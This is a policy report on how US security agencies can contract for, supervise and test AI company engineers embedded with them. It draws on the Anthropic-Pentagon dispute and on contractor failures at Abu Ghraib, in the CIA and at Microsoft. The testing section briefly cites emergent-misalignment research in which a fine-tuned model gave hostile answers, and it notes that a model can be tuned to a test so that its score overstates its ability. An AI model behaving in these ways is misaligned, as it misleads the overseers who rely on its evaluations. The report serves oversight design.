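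An engineer can loosen a safeguard in minutes, but a formal dispute over the change will usually end long after the model has been used. Agreements on embedded staff therefore need their own faster procedures.

### Who decides what the model may do

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department wants no usage limits beyond those in statute. Hegseth also told officials to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards, such as a model's refusals, as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar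 clause.

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the law, and military officers answer for breaking it, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon's case is also practical, because a commander cannot plan around a tool whose supplier may object halfway through an operation. Michael complained that Anthropic expected the department to call it for permission to depart from the company's limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same practical point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company is free to criticise the government or refuse its business, but argues that a supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty when it reserves control over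 lawful uses.

Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions on two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, and its defence policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He presented the limits as based on a supplier's knowledge of how its product fails, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company if it disagreed.

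OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies. The limits rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI relies on a cloud-only deployment, a safety stack that it runs, and its own cleared staff to enforce them. It argues that this protects its limits better than Anthropic's earlier contract did, because other companies had relied mainly on usage policies. The district court found that Anthropic's policy for defence work was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it, which partly supports OpenAI's comparison.

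But OpenAI's method works only while the Pentagon tolerates it. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman also told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions. The safety stack could block a use the Pentagon considers lawful, and the published terms do not specify whether the block or the right to all lawful uses would prevail.

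The Pentagon has a good argument against a company approving operations one at a time, but it is weaker against a prohibition agreed in advance, because a commander can plan around the prohibition and the department can reject it by choosing another supplier. Anthropic's wording was clearer than OpenAI's, which leaves much for the government to decide, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, as OpenAI does. An agreement could combine Anthropic's explicit prohibitions with OpenAI's technical controls, if the agency would sign it.

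### The supply-chain-risk designation

The negotiations broke down in late February. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

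Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two laws, which led to two court cases. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) contests the designation under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The other case, in California, concerned section 3252 of title 10, an older and narrower defence provision.

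On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email about a new contract that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here". The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

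On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped the model's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department would need new versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might prevent Claude from performing functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

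The two courts can both be right about the statutes because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. They disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law targets deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

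For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. An official should check for a decision before relying on the September ruling.

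While the ruling stands, it weakens the position of any vendor that wants to limit what its embedded engineers do. The word "deems" suggests that the court will give weight to the department's own reading of a contract. If an agreement is vague about when an engineer may decline a task, the department could treat a refusal as interference with an authorised function. An express right to decline, signed by both sides, would make that argument harder to sustain, though a designation would still be possible.

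### Reading OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI has published some of its contract language, first on 28 February and then in an amendment on 2 March. The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not forbid this use where none of the three requires human control, and the Pentagon writes the department policy itself.

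OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published clauses include a date only for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023. They name the surveillance laws without limiting the reference to their current versions. Wording that does so may exist elsewhere in the contract, and an overseer should ask to see it.

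Under the March amendment, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment adds that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, objects that the government often treats the collection of Americans' data as incidental to some other purpose. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, arguably without intentionally surveilling any of them.

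An embedded engineer could face the same difficulty. Suppose a command asks for a tool that picks out suspicious travel patterns in purchased location data from a foreign port. Some of the phones will belong to Americans. The engineer could make the tool discard those records, mark them for review or include them with the rest. Including them would produce profiles of Americans even though nobody had set out to monitor them. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results like these or adding controls for handling them.

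The amendment opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". These words may reinforce the prohibition, so that the department must obey both it and the law, or they may limit it, so that the contract forbids only what the law already forbids. Tillipman favours the second reading because the agreement generally defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets.

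The second sentence of the amendment gives OpenAI a reasonable reply. The government already buys personal data and considers this lawful, so a clause that bars using such data for deliberate tracking seems to add something to existing law. But the amendment is also ambiguous about searches, which weakens the reply. Laperruque notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The amendment does mention the "use" of purchased data, but the published terms don't define tracking or monitoring, so the parties could still disagree about whether a search counts as either.

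The published amendment does not contain the exclusion of defence intelligence agencies that OpenAI announced with it. The exclusion may be in an unpublished part of the contract, or it may be only an assurance, which would be harder to enforce. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff could use the system in a joint task force, or have another part of the department run a request for them. An embedded engineer at a combatant command could face this situation, because such commands work closely with intelligence agencies. The contract should state whether the exclusion depends on who types the request, who asked for it or who receives the answer.

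The published contract clauses do not mention OpenAI's staff. In its own description of the deal, OpenAI promises cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop", but does not explain which decisions the loop covers or whether anyone in it can stop one. The "System Oversight" section of the February amendment, which is entirely blacked out, might answer these questions. It could give OpenAI's researchers real power to intervene or deal only with technical maintenance, and the heading does not show which. Members of the armed services committees, who can handle classified material, should ask for that section first.

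### Whether a contract can replace a law

Tillipman calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and thinks it is inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Part of her objection is that a contract binds only its signatories, who can change it in private, whereas a statute follows public debate and applies to everyone. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days, after a public backlash rather than any formal review, and Altman announced the changes on social media.

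She also objects that the remedies come too late. The government decides what is lawful and acts on its decision, and the contractor can dispute it only afterwards. Ending the contract withdraws the technology but does not undo past uses, and ending it may not even be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. The government is also cutting back the procurement rules that used to supply basic protections, which leaves more to each negotiation. She concludes that Congress and the courts should settle these questions.

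The best reply is that a contract can add to public law without replacing it, because the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever the contract contains, as Tillipman accepts. Negotiators can also act in weeks and specify details that no legislature would, such as who may change a classifier. Technical controls can stop a forbidden use as it happens, and Tillipman agrees that they may achieve what contract terms cannot. If companies waited for Congress before asking for any limits, there would be no additional protection in the meantime.

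This reply is convincing for the supervision of embedded staff. The agency and the vendor direct the engineers, hold the records and can act on a breach, so an agreement between them can provide most of the supervision needed. The reply is much less convincing for surveillance and lethal force. The people whom a model helps to watch or target did not sign the contract, probably cannot sue under it and may never learn that it exists. The agency and the vendor can also waive a protection without asking the people it covers. Congress should therefore decide which uses of models for surveillance and lethal force to allow, while the agreement controls what the engineers do.

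### The clauses an agreement on embedded staff needs

Seven clauses would deal with the main failures that embedding company staff makes possible. In an other transaction agreement, the parties have to write out all seven, because few default terms apply if they leave one out. If the model comes through an integrator, the agency should require the integrator to put matching terms in its contract with the developer.

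1. Tasking authority. The agreement should name the officials who may give the engineers work and the kinds of work they may give. This prevents a commander from turning the nearest engineer into an extra member of staff. OpenAI's amendment lets its engineers work in "warfighting support settings", but no public text identifies whose instructions they follow there. The clause should also require a written order from an authorised official before an engineer runs a model against a live foreign system.

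2. Named approvers. Each decision about the model needs a government post that approves it, with a deputy for nights and weekends. Otherwise, an engineer may raise a threshold because analysts complained, or start a run because nobody else was on duty. The clause should also keep the old version of a model in use until the approver has accepted the new one. Lee and colleagues report that the Pentagon wants access to new models within 30 days of public release, which could put an approver under pressure to sign before testing is complete.

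3. Access to records. The vendor should keep a record of every change to training data, instructions, thresholds, tools and model versions, with the account that made it, in a form that government staff can read. The agency's inspector general should be able to see these records without the vendor's permission. This prevents an investigation from depending on a log that only the company under investigation can explain. An ordinary audit clause may not be enough, because auditors mainly use it to check costs and payments.

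4. Incident notice. Each side should have to tell the other about certain events within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours. The list could include an unapproved run, a failed safeguard and a use outside the agreement. Both sides need to name a cleared person to receive the notice, so that an engineer's report of a breach reaches someone who can act on it. A formal channel would also have given Anthropic a better way to raise its concerns about the Maduro operation than asking Palantir.

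5. A stop-work right. The agency should be able to halt any task or remove any engineer at once. The vendor needs a narrower right to withdraw its staff from a task that breaks the agreement, without shutting down the model. This would let an engineer step back before harm occurs instead of continuing through months of dispute, and would also meet the Pentagon's objection to a supplier that can disable a system during an operation. Under an ordinary defence contract, the mandatory disputes clause requires the company to keep performing. It may therefore be safer to define forbidden tasks as outside the contract than to create an exception to that duty. The clause should also protect the company's performance record when it uses the right in good faith.

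6. Conflict-of-interest limits. Embedded engineers should not evaluate competing models, recommend purchases from their employer or pass on what they learn about the agency's future needs. They should also disclose any shares they hold in the vendor. These limits prevent an agency from paying for advice that is really salesmanship, and replace some of the ethics rules that contractors escape. A waiting period before an engineer moves to the vendor's sales team would protect the agency after the assignment ends. The agency should still let engineers report faults to the vendor's technical staff, through a channel that removes classified details.

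7. Exit terms. The agreement should set a transition period, keep its limits in force until the period ends, and list what the vendor must hand over. This prevents an agency from losing a critical system overnight, as some customers did when Anthropic cut off Mythos in June. It also protects a vendor from having to serve indefinitely on terms it has rejected. Trope recalls that the Army and Air Force had trouble changing how they maintained aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22 because they had not bought the rights to the technical data. A vendor will rarely give up the model itself, but the agency can secure the standing instructions, threshold settings, test results and its own training examples. It should also close the engineers' accounts on the day they leave, and have its own staff rebuild the application on another model once before the contract ends.

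## Supervising the staff day to day

Once the agency and the vendor sign an agreement, officials have to apply it every day to people who may understand the model much better than they do. In an Iraqi prison, in the CIA's secret detention programme and on the Pentagon's cloud computers, American security agencies have already relied on outside specialists whom the responsible officials did not effectively supervise.

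### The chain of supervision

Formally, the contracting officer oversees the company through a contracting officer's representative. *Interagency Contracting* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the representative as generally an official with technical expertise at the agency that needs the service. The representative checks the work against the contract, tells the company about deficiencies and directs it to correct them. Under the procedures GAO examined, the contracting officer had to check the representative's training and set out the duties in a letter, and the representative could have to report back every month.

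Commanders and mission managers are outside this chain. For embedded AI staff, the powers would normally divide as follows:

| Person | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Change, add or end contracted work; appoint the representative | Judge changes to a model without technical advice |
| Contracting officer's representative | Inspect the work and have the company correct faults | Change the contract or add work to it |
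| Commander or mission manager | Set priorities, control access to data, halt an operation | Add work to the contract or manage the engineers as employees |
| Vendor's team leader | Assign tasks to engineers, set their hours, discipline them | Make a decision for the government |

Even a small request can cause problems. Suppose a commander asks an engineer to connect the model to another database, an afternoon's work. The commander has no power to add the work, the vendor may later claim payment for it, and nobody has considered whether a contractor may do it. The request should have gone to the representative, who could confirm that the contract covered it or refer it to the contracting officer.

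Officials must also avoid treating the engineers as their own employees. The government normally hires its staff under the civil service laws, so the procurement rules forbid personal services contracts unless a statute allows them. The main test is whether an official exercises relatively continuous supervision and control over the company's staff. Other factors that count against an arrangement are staff working on government premises with government equipment, and the agency expecting to need them for more than a year. Many embedded engineers will meet several of these conditions from their first day.

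An official can control the model without acting as the engineers' employer, even though this rule seems to discourage the close supervision that the work needs. A mission manager can reject a new version, close an account or stop a run, because these are decisions about the agency's system and mission. Approving an engineer's holidays, writing their appraisal or directing their work hour by hour is much riskier.

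Defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA may have more freedom. Section 129b of title 10 allows personal services contracts that directly support their missions, if the services are urgent or unique and the department has no practicable alternative. Counsel should confirm the current wording of the statute and the procurement rule. Such a contract would not by itself let an engineer make inherently governmental decisions.

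### How authority drifts to the expert

An expert contractor can gain authority that no official meant to give away. Suppose the mission manager at the invented signals-intelligence agency asks the vendor's team leader what the model needs next. The team leader recommends another round of training, and the manager, who has no other proposal to compare it with, agrees. The representative copies the team leader's summary of the results into a required monthly report. When the contract comes up for renewal, the contracting officer asks for a statement of what the agency needs, and only the team leader can write one.

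Each of these steps saves time and none looks improper, but after a year the vendor has chosen the work, described its results and written the case for buying more. This happens faster in a military command, where officers change posts every few years and an engineer may soon have been there longest.

An inspector can look for signs of this in ordinary paperwork. The agency's statement of its needs may share whole sentences with the vendor's proposal, or a year of monthly reports may mention no faults. Another sign is that officials have to call the team leader to find out what the model did the night before.

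### Abu Ghraib: interrogators on a computer contract

By August 2003 the US Army urgently needed interrogators in Iraq. It had not planned for an insurgency, and the Pentagon's only contracting office in the country was busy buying basics such as portable toilets and water trucks. The Army turned to a Department of the Interior office in Arizona that did other agencies' purchasing for a fee. GAO found that over eight months this office issued 11 orders worth more than $66 million to a company called CACI, six for interrogation, screening and other intelligence work and five for logistics.

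The office placed all 11 orders on a contract for information technology. To fit the contract's job categories, an interrogator became a "senior functional analyst" and a screener became a "training specialist". CACI said it had picked categories whose prices would cover its costs and profit. Interior's inspector general and the agency that ran the contract later found that 10 of the 11 orders fell outside the contract's scope.

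On paper, the contracting officer's representative oversaw the contractors. Interior never checked that the Army officials in this role had suitable training, and with one exception it sent their appointment letters months late or not at all. The contracting officer did not press for the monthly reports. No representative worked on site with the contractors, and an interrogator who had been at Abu Ghraib prison told GAO they had had no contact with one. The representative in Baghdad relied on soldiers at the prison to report problems, but nobody had told those soldiers how to oversee contractors.

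The Army investigation led by Major General George Fay found that Captain Carolyn Wood, the officer in charge of interrogation operations, relied on CACI's site manager to interview arriving contractors and assign them to jobs (Government Executive, *Bad to Worse*, 2004). Wood said she "never received any parameters or guidance" on how to use the contractors. CACI said military officials decided when its employees moved from one job to another. Both accounts can be true, since an officer who approves an assignment without knowing the person's background is mostly accepting someone else's recommendation.

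Fay's investigation alleged that 23 members of the military intelligence brigade and four contractors had taken part in abuse, and that another six members and two contractors had failed to report it. The investigation treated the lack of contractor oversight as one of several contributing factors. Former detainees later sued CACI.

An early sign of trouble came when the contracting officer doubted that interrogation belonged on a computer contract and asked CACI to explain, first orally and then in writing. CACI was the wrong party to ask because it stood to gain from the orders. Interior's policy required a legal review of orders this large, where someone with no stake in the answer could have considered the same question, but the contracting office skipped the review.

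CACI employees helped draft the statements of work, one of which went into the official file on the company's letterhead. They also drafted a justification for giving CACI more work without competition. GAO concluded that the company had "effectively replaced government decision-makers" in several parts of the process.

An agency in a hurry to get AI engineers could repeat much of this. It may use whichever contract is already open, and the label "technical support" can hide the fact that an engineer runs operations, just as "senior functional analyst" hid an interrogator's real job. A representative who lacks the clearance to enter the room where the engineers work can supervise them no better than one stationed in another city.

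The contract interrogators at Abu Ghraib had direct physical power over prisoners in a war zone, whereas an AI company's engineer in a secure office affects people indirectly, through the model. The Army also had trained interrogators of its own who could have judged the contractors' work, while an agency with embedded AI staff may have nobody who can judge theirs. Putting a representative in the room would therefore solve less of the problem than it would have at Abu Ghraib.

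### The CIA's contract psychologists

After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA held at least 119 people in a secret detention programme. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded, in findings released in December 2014, that two contract psychologists had devised these techniques. Government Executive's *Psychologists' $81M Torture Contract Exposes CIA's 'Remarkably Broad' Acquisition Authorities* (2014) identifies them as James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. Both had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American personnel for capture, but neither had experience as an interrogator or specialised knowledge of al-Qaeda.

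Mitchell and Jessen then personally used the techniques on some of the CIA's most important detainees. They also assessed whether detainees, including some they were interrogating themselves, were psychologically fit for the techniques to continue, and whether the programme was effective. In 2005 they formed a company for this work, and the CIA soon outsourced almost every part of the programme. The company's contract could have exceeded $180 million, and the CIA had paid $81 million when it ended the contract in 2009. In 2008 contractors made up 85% of the workforce in the CIA unit that ran detention and interrogation.

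The psychological evaluation was supposed to give someone other than the interrogator a reason to stop, so it could not work as a control when the interrogator was also the evaluator. Headquarters also had to authorise the techniques, but interrogators used them on at least 17 detainees without this approval. Supervisors noticed some of the breaches at the time but rarely took action against the interrogators.

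The CIA's attempts to measure the programme's results failed for other reasons. Staff who had helped develop and manage the programme wrote some of the internal assessments, and contractors with a financial interest in expanding it wrote others. In 2005, after its inspector general recommended a review of each technique, the CIA asked two outsiders to assess the whole programme. One relied on facts chosen by the programme's staff, admitted lacking the expertise to judge the techniques, and still called the programme a "great success". The other found no objective way to measure whether the techniques worked. Outside reviewers did not help when they could not obtain the evidence independently or evaluate it.

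According to the findings transcribed in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, the CIA asked the Department of Justice to approve the techniques in July 2002, after consulting the psychologists and with very little internal debate. Better-qualified people were available in other parts of the government that had interrogation experience, but the CIA did not contact them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *2 psychologists applied interrogation methods* (2014) quotes an email of 16 June 2003 in which a CIA medical professional urged "an effort to define roles and responsibilities" before the two psychologists' "arrogance and narcissism" caused conflict in the field. They had not yet formed their company, so the CIA could easily have separated their roles, but it expanded their work instead. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, managers regularly overrode objections from staff,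 and supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing.

MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) records that the committee's Republican members rejected the report as biased and objected that the committee had not spoken to key witnesses. Those objections are strongest against the committee's judgement of whether the programme produced useful intelligence. They are weaker against its findings about the payments and the psychologists' overlapping roles, because a reader can check these against contracts and cables without relying on anyone's recollection.

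The hypothetical AI team combines roles in much the same way. Its engineers train the model, test it and report the score, so the agency has only the company's own assessment of the model.

The comparison is partly unfair to the engineers, who are usually real experts in what they sell and whose work has nothing like the cruelty of the CIA's techniques. Their work is also easier to check, because an agency can give a model intercepts that its own analysts have already summarised and count the model's mistakes. The agency therefore has less excuse than the CIA had for leaving the assessment to the contractor.

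### Microsoft's digital escorts

At Abu Ghraib, the contractors' official monitor was not on site. Someone was present for every change to the Pentagon's cloud systems, but their presence did not amount to supervision.

The US government requires people who handle sensitive defence data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft wanted to use its engineers abroad, including in China, to maintain the cloud systems it ran for the Pentagon, so it used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the systems. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025. It had been critical to Microsoft winning federal cloud business a decade earlier.

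Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department* quotes ProPublica's podcast on how the process worked. An engineer abroad wrote a block of code to solve a problem and sent it to the escort, who copied and pasted it into the system. The engineer never entered the system directly, so the arrangement followed the rule as Microsoft understood it.

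The escorts were the safeguard, and it failed because many of them had much less technical skill than the engineers they were watching. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that if someone ran a malicious script with a name that suggested it repaired servers, the escorts "would have no idea". The data at risk included material that directly supports military operations. ProPublica's reporting exposed this weakness but did not establish that anyone had exploited it.

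The sign in this case was public. ProPublica's researcher found patents related to the system by searching the US patent office's site for "Microsoft" and "escort". A Pentagon official who did the same could have asked who needed escorting. The official would not have found the answer in the security plan Microsoft had given the department, because according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy, the plan did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft, however, repeatedly said it had disclosed the arrangement.

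Within days of the first report, Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers should never maintain or access the department's systems, and Microsoft changed its practice. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. New rules in September barred cloud vendors from using staff in China on the department's systems and required a digital record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

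These rules address the risk of espionage. They do less about the escorts' lack of skill, because a maintenance record is useful only if someone who understands it reads it.

A mission manager who approves a new threshold they can't explain is in much the same position as an escort pasting in a script. But unlike the engineers that escorts work with, embedded AI staff in American agencies need clearances and work on the premises, so the main worry is honest error or a decision that nobody authorised. A clearance is evidence that the engineer can keep secrets, but it doesn't show whether the official can follow the work.

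### Whether the three cases are fair evidence

A vendor could object that these are three notorious failures picked from decades of contracting. Contractors repair aircraft, translate documents and run computer networks for security agencies, mostly without scandal. Government employees commit abuses too. Fay's investigation linked 27 people to abuse in the military intelligence brigade, and 23 of them were not contractors. The CIA's own officers ran a detention site called COBALT, where untrained staff carried out unauthorised interrogations. In November 2002 a detainee there, partly naked and chained to a concrete floor, died of suspected hypothermia. The officer in charge was junior and had no relevant experience.

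The objection is right that replacing the contractors with officials would not by itself have prevented the abuse. But the figures do not show that contractors were safer. CACI said it never had more than 10 interrogators at Abu Ghraib at one time, so four is a large number, even if more than 10 served there in total. COBALT also failed because no single unit at headquarters had clear responsibility for interrogations, which would be a problem whoever employed the staff. The CIA's leaders and senior lawyers later admitted that they had known little or nothing about the site's operations.

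The lack of scandal elsewhere is weaker evidence of good supervision than it appears. Microsoft used escorts for nearly a decade before this became a public controversy. In April 2003 an internal review rated the Interior contracting office "highly effective" while recording that it skipped legal reviews and accepted companies' prices without much analysis. Interior's headquarters then cited the rating as a reason not to watch the office closely. Even fewer outsiders can notice a problem in classified AI work.

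Three cases are too few to show how often supervision fails. An agency that treated every engineer as a likely culprit would waste the few technical people it has. The strictest checks should apply to decisions that officials cannot judge without help, such as those about training data and refusal thresholds, and to any run against a live foreign system.

### Checks that would catch the same failures

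The basic requirement is a supervisor who is ready before the work starts. In a separate 2005 report on defence service contracts, GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign properly trained monitors by the date it awards a contract. For embedded AI staff, the agency could refuse to open any engineer's account until the representative has a deputy to cover nights and the training and clearance to watch the work.

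Four further checks address the particular ways in which supervision failed in the three cases.

#### An official who can explain the change

Before approving a change, the official should explain to a colleague, without the vendor's help, what the model will do differently, what the worst plausible mistake is and how to reverse the change. The vendor can teach the official beforehand.

Suppose an engineer proposes to raise the threshold for blocking requests about explosives. The official should be able to explain, for example, that the model will answer about 40 more requests a week, and that three of the 50 requests the official sampled looked doubtful. "It will improve performance" is too vague. If the official cannot give a specific explanation, the change should wait or go to a small trial group.

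An official can pass this check by memorising the vendor's briefing, so the colleague should ask at least one question that the briefing does not answer. An inspector can test the supervisor in the same way, by choosing five changes from the past month and asking the official who signed them to explain each one.

#### A second technical reader

Someone who doesn't work for the vendor and has the skill to understand the change should examine it before it takes effect. This could be a government engineer from another team or a cleared specialist from a research centre. Microsoft's escorts had access but not enough skill, and one of the CIA's outside reviewers had neither the skill nor independent access to the facts. The reviewer needs skill, independent access to the facts and the authority to delay a change.

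The reader also needs a consistent method. The Interior contracting office had a second person review its contracting actions, but GAO found that these reviewers often had little experience and that the format of their reviews varied. Some staff described the contracting officers' own reviews as a "rubber stamp".

Agencies will struggle to find enough readers because the government has managed to hire so few technologists. One reader could serve several teams by examining every change to training data or model versions before release, and only a sample of the smaller edits afterwards. This would miss some mistakes, but a vendor's account of its own work would be less likely to go unchallenged for a year.

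#### Limits on combined roles

No one person should propose a change, carry it out and judge whether it worked. Because a vendor's engineers share an employer, someone outside the company should judge the result. For the same reason, an engineer who steered a run should not write the only account of what it achieved, and the team leader should not draft the agency's case for renewing the contract.

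This limit should also apply to officials. A mission manager whose promotion depends on the model's success has a reason to overlook its faults, much as the CIA staff who managed the detention programme had a reason to rate it highly.

A small team cannot always keep the roles apart. If a model fails at night and only one engineer is on duty, that engineer may have to diagnose the fault, repair it and confirm that it works. The agency can allow this as long as the engineer records each step and a second person reviews the repair the next day. An inspector should count these exceptions, because a team that has one every week has stopped separating the roles.

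#### A periodic test of running without the vendor

The agency should regularly test whether it can work without the company. In one test, the company's engineers stay away for a day while the agency's own staff change a standing instruction, stop a run and restore the previous version of the model. In the other, the model is unavailable, and analysts have to finish the day's most important work by hand or with another company's model. The agency needs both tests because it could pass one and fail the other.

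Parts of the NSA faced something like the second version when they lost Mythos 5 in June 2026. Defense One reported that the loss could disrupt at least some of the agency's work. According to Axios, the NSA had been using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which suggests that the agency had no equally good substitute ready. No public account describes how the analysts managed.

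A planned test is safer, because the agency can choose a quiet day and keep the system available for emergencies. It should not withdraw the engineers or the model during a live operation. The first test can come with a week's notice, which gives the engineers a reason to write down what only they know. Later tests should come without notice, or the agency will mostly measure how well the vendor prepared it.

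The staff should record every task they could not complete and how long the others took. If the failed tasks belong to a critical function, the agency needs to train or hire people who can do them. For a minor tool, it may reasonably decide to keep depending on the vendor. The mission manager should put that decision in writing, with a date for the next test.

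## Testing the customised model and recording its use

The agency has to test the model after an engineer changes it, because an official needs to know what the change did in order to judge it. It also has to keep a record of the model's use so that an investigator judging a decision made with the model knows how it was set up at the time.

### Why customisation calls for new tests

A vendor tests a model before releasing it, but the results apply only to the version it tested. Further training can change how a model behaves even on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions that had nothing to do with code. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user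 wanted flawed code for a security class.

An agency that trains a model to attack foreign networks might use similar material. Newer models may react differently, but the agency has to test its own version to find out.

Changes to instructions, thresholds and tools also require new tests, even though they don't alter the model itself. A model that summarises documents reliably may make worse mistakes once it can send commands to other machines. The agency should test the whole system, including any integrator's platform. The Brennan Center for Justice describes a US Navy exercise in which drone boats from one company ran on another company's software. Problems between the two companies' systems led the Navy to halt operations for safety reasons.

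The basic test runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares the results by subject as well as overall. Suppose the invented signals-intelligence agency tests its model on 500 intercepts that its own analysts have already summarised, 50 of them in one dialect. The old version makes 40 serious errors, four of them in the dialect. The new version makes 20, 10 of them in the dialect. A mission manager who saw only that the total had halved would approve the change, even though errors in the dialect had more than doubled.

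The agency should also set the pass mark before it sees the results. The Brennan Center for Justice recounts that in 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to develop augmented reality headsets. A year later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by the time a congressman revealed that most soldiers in testing had reported at least one physical impairment.

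The agency could run all 500 test cases after further training or a new model version, and only an automated set of 50 after a change to the standing instructions.

### Who could run the tests

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Knows how the model usually fails and has the tools to measure it | Sells the model, and may be testing its own engineers' work |
| Agency's programme office | Knows the mission and has real cases | Wants the project to succeed and may lack technical staff |
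| Independent government tester | Has no stake in the sale or the project | Has few staff and may not understand frontier models |
| Cleared outside evaluator | Specialises in testing such models | Needs a clearance, the agency's permission and independence from the vendor |

The programme office can choose the test cases and set the pass mark, and the vendor can use some of the cases to find and fix faults. An independent tester should then score the model on cases the vendor has never seen. Otherwise, engineers may adapt the model to the test, even without meaning to, and the score will overstate how well it handles new material.

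### The cuts to Pentagon testing

The Pentagon has fewer independent testers than it did two years ago. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times (2025), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to the forces.

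GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The reorganisation also interrupted a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the office's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. Having fewer secure workspaces made it harder for them to oversee classified programmes.

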